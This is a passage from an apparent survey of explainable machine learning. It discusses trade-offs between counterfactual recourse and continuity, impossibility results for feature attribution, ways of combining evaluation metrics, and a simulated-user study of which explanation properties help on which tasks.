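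Counterfactual explanations fail in the opposite way. They provide recourse whenever it exists, so for some models they must change abruptly between nearby inputs. If a model rejects everyone whose features fall inside a circle, anyone off-centre has one shortest way out, but a person at the exact centre has equally short routes in every direction. Two people on opposite sides of the centre are told to move in opposite directions, however close together they are.

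Whether the lender's model has this conflict depends on how far applicants can move. Suppose they want to raise their rating by 0.05. If they can move a distance of 0.08, "raise both scores equally" works for everyone, because each score rises by about 0.057. This advice is continuous because it is the same for every applicant. If they can move only 0.06, equal increases raise each score by about 0.042, which is too little. A must then put most of the effort into the first score, and B into the second. No direction halfway between these works for anyone, so a method that always provides recourse must change its advice abruptly somewhere between A and B.

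Fokkema and colleagues discuss several ways round the problem. One is to accept jumps at exceptional inputs, but people near each jump could still find someone similar who got very different advice. Another is to use simple models. If the model only accepts or refuses, the shortest successful change varies continuously as long as the accepted inputs form a convex set, meaning that everyone on the straight line between two accepted applicants is accepted too. A lender who required both scores to reach a threshold would meet this condition, but one who required only the better score to reach it would not.

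Fokkema and colleagues prefer to change what the explanation has to provide. It could use new features in which the model is linear. For this lender, "raise your best score" is correct for both A and B, but each still has to look up which score that is, so the jump moves to that step. Or the explanation could list every option. A would learn that the rating rises by 0.05 if the first score rises by 0.05 or the second by 0.07, and B would get the same figures with the scores swapped. These figures change gradually from one applicant to the next. If none of this is possible, Fokkema and colleagues would keep recourse and give up continuity because recourse is the purpose of the explanation, which seems right for a refused applicant.

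### What a complete attribution leaves open

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines methods that satisfy two popular conditions, completeness and linearity. Completeness here means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. Linearity means that when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both conditions.

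Suppose a user wants to infer from such an attribution how the model responds to one feature near the input, for instance whether raising the feature raises or lowers the output. Sensitivity and specificity are the chances of a right answer in each of the two cases, for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any rule that uses only the attribution,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

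Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no rule can guarantee more than random guessing does.

The models f(x) = x and g(x) = min(3x, 1 − x), which each take one feature, show why. Both return 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 0.5 at x = 0.5, so a complete method must give the feature an attribution of 0.5 in both cases. Yet a small increase in x from 0.5 raises the output of f and lowers the output of g. The proof extends this idea by showing that, whatever the model does near the input, changing its behaviour further away can give the attribution any value.

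The theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that the baseline extends beyond the neighbourhood the user is asking about, as a black image or a set of training data normally does. The second is that the possible models are varied enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. If the user already knows that the model is linear, the theorem doesn't apply, and the attribution can give the right answer.

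A guarantee that fails for the worst model might still hold for most models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied the average case. For one family of simple curves with a randomly chosen coefficient, the sign of the attribution was wrong at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at predicting which direction of change would raise the output and at identifying which features the output was sensitive to. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but every method was close to random on images.

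Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, for small enough changes, the gradient shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature. For larger changes, they recommend running the model many times on altered inputs. A complete attribution is still useful. A's Shapley value of 0.245 for the second score is a reasonable share of the credit, but it doesn't show whether a slightly higher second score would help A, and in this case it wouldn't.

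### Combining the scores

When no method scores best on every metric, someone has to decide how much each score counts. Schiller and colleagues, for example, ran eight metrics on each of their uncertainty attributions, which explain a model's uncertainty rather than its prediction. The metrics cover five properties, four of them from the Co-12 list. The fifth, conveyance, means that extra uncertainty in a feature should show up in its attribution. One test of conveyance pushes a feature far outside its normal range and checks whether it moves up the ranking. Another compares the attribution with a mathematical approximation of how uncertainty spreads through the network. Although both tests are meant to measure conveyance, their scores were almost uncorrelated.

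The table shows three of the eight metrics for the wine-quality model. Monte-Carlo dropout estimates the model's uncertainty by running the network repeatedly with random units switched off. Feature flipping tests faithfulness by removing features. The last column gives each method's average rank across the three metrics. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | Complexity | Feature flipping | Relative input stability | Average rank |
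|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | 1.722 | 1.115 | 24.1 | 2.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.704 | 1.119 | 25.9 | 2.33 |
| Gradient-times-input | 1.695 | 1.124 | 26.2 | 2.67 |
| SHAP | 2.378 | 1.219 | 4.5 | 3.67 |
| LIME | 2.356 | 1.209 | 510.4 | 4.33 |

Reporting each score separately keeps all the information, including that SHAP scores best on stability but is beaten on the other two metrics. But it leaves the choice to the reader, who may have no better basis for it than the researchers did, and it lets anyone quote only the metric that favours their own method.

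Adding the raw scores makes SHAP the winner by far, with 8.1 against 26.9 for LRP, but only because relative input stability has much larger values than the other metrics. Relative input stability is also the least trustworthy of the three metrics, since Schiller and colleagues found that a few extreme inputs determined its average.

Rescaling each column to run from 0 to 1 puts LRP first, but the worst method then determines how much the differences between the others count, even if nobody would choose that method. For example, LRP's rescaled stability score is 0.04 with LIME in the comparison and 0.90 without it.

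Averaging ranks also puts LRP first. Saifullah and colleagues averaged ranks when comparing document-reading models because the scale of the raw scores varied between settings. But ranks ignore the size of a difference. LRP's lead of 0.004 over Integrated Gradients on feature flipping counts as much as the gap between 26.2 and 510.4 on stability. Saifullah and colleagues therefore added significance tests, and found that many methods with clearly different average ranks were statistically indistinguishable. The order can also depend on how uncertainty is estimated. When Schiller and colleagues estimated it by switching off random connections instead of units, Integrated Gradients came first across the same three metrics, and LRP fell to a tie for third.

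The choice of metrics implicitly determines how much each property counts in an average rank. If a tester added two more measures of size that ranked the methods exactly as complexity does, gradient-times-input would have the best average rank, although no explanation had changed. Of the 17 metrics that Saifullah and colleagues used, nine measure faithfulness and two measure robustness. A plain average over all 17 would give faithfulness more than half of the weight merely because researchers have invented more ways to measure it. They avoided this by also averaging within each criterion. However, five of the faithfulness metrics rank methods in much the same way, so together they can still outweigh the other four in that group's average.

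A weighted sum at least makes the weights visible, but they mean little until the losses have comparable units. In the calculation for A and B, λ = 1 doesn't necessarily treat the losses equally, because the balance would change if the tester measured either loss on another scale.

The last option is to keep every candidate unless another is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) use this idea to generate explanations in *Multi-objective Feature Attribution Explanation For Explainable Machine Learning*. Their method, MOFAE, searches for a varied set of attributions that make the best trade-offs between faithfulness, sensitivity to changes in the input, and complexity. Different users can then choose different attributions from the set.

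This requires no weights, but it may eliminate few methods. In the table it removes only LIME, which LRP beats on all three metrics. Integrated Gradients remains, although no weighting of the ranks could make it the sole winner, because its ranks (2, 2 and 3) lie exactly halfway between those of LRP (3, 1 and 2) and gradient-times-input (1, 3 and 4). The set can also include worthless explanations, since no method can beat a constant explanation on continuity. Someone still has to set a minimum for faithfulness and then choose from what remains.

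Tadesse and colleagues point out that MOFAE's search is partly random, so a user can't choose a particular balance. In their tests, MOFAE sometimes missed large parts of the range of possible trade-offs, while their own method covered the range consistently and let the user move along it by changing the weights. They scored all the methods on the losses that their method minimises, so we should expect it to have some advantage.

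### When a metric becomes the target

According to a summary of *Feature Attribution Explanation Based on Multi-Objective Evolutionary Learning* (2024), its method, MOFAE, outperformed existing methods on faithfulness, sensitivity and complexity, the properties it was built to optimise. This shows that the search can find explanations that score better than those from existing methods, but it is much weaker evidence that the explanations are better in ways the metrics don't measure.

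In the two-score model, the gradient at A has a perfect infidelity of 0 for small changes but does worse than the Shapley attribution when the tester removes whole features. If a search had picked the gradient for its low infidelity on small changes, that 0 would reflect the search criterion and would not prove that the gradient is faithful.

Researchers can also optimise the model for a metric. Hinterleitner and Bartz-Beielstein (2025) tune a model's settings for both predictive accuracy and agreement between attribution methods. This could help, because attribution methods agree on linear models, so the tuning may favour models that behave more simply. But once researchers select a model because its explanations agree, that agreement is no longer independent evidence that the explanations are right.

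One precaution is to keep some metrics out of the optimisation and use them only for the final test. These metrics should work differently from those being optimised, because a method that exploits one removal test will probably do well on another. Testing the method on a model whose workings are known would be a better check.

### Which property helps with which task

If the properties conflict, the choice of which to favour might depend on what the explanation is for. Subhash and colleagues hoped to use properties this way to screen explanation methods before expensive studies with people. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) tried it on three tasks in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*. They used simulated users, each a very small decision tree, to predict which kind of explanation would help most, then tested the predictions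 on people.

They built the explanations to have particular properties instead of taking them from existing methods. They required each explanation to be sparse (to use few features), robust, both or neither, and made it as faithful as possible within that limit. The same approach works for applicants A and B, with faithfulness measured against the gradient. Requiring one non-zero entry gives a faithfulness loss of 0, because the gradients already have only one. Requiring identical attributions gives (0.5, 0.5) for both applicants, with a loss of 1. Requiring both properties gives, for example, (0.5, 0) for both applicants, with a loss of 1.5.

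The participants made decisions about the health of imaginary aliens, so they had no prior knowledge to rely on. Each saw one kind of explanation, studied 10 cases with the right answers, and then answered 30 questions. Of the 287 people recruited, 156 passed the comprehension checks.

| Task | Prediction from simulated users | All participants | Better-performing half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a forbidden feature affected the output | Faithful explanations beat the other three kinds | Confirmed | Confirmed |
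| Say whether the output will rise or fall after a change | Robust explanations beat the other three kinds | Confirmed only against sparse ones | Confirmed |
| Predict the output | Faithful and sparse explanations both beat the two robust kinds | Confirmed only for faithful against sparse and robust | Confirmed for faithful explanations |

A fourth test repeated the prediction task under time pressure, where the simulated users had done best with sparse explanations. No difference was significant among all participants, but the better-performing half did better with sparse explanations than with faithful ones. Across the four tests, 7 of the 17 predicted differences held among all participants and 13 held among the better half. No significant result went against a prediction.

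This is good evidence that the most useful property can change with the task. It is weaker evidence of how often or how much the choice matters in practice. Each condition had about 10 people, so the better half was about five. Nofshin and colleagues also chose models in which the properties conflict, and test questions on which they expected the kinds of explanation to give different results. Ordinary models and questions would probably show smaller differences.

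The result for robust explanations can also be read another way. The model in that task followed a steady trend with small waves on top, much like f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(20x). At x = 0.157 the gradient of this function is about −1, because the curve is briefly falling, yet raising x by 0.5 raises the output by about 0.55. The question in the task was about a change large enough for the trend to matter more than the waves. The robust explanation described the trend, while the "faithful" explanation was accurate about tiny changes. So the participants may have needed an explanation that was faithful to changes of the size they were asked about, rather than one that was less faithful and more continuous.
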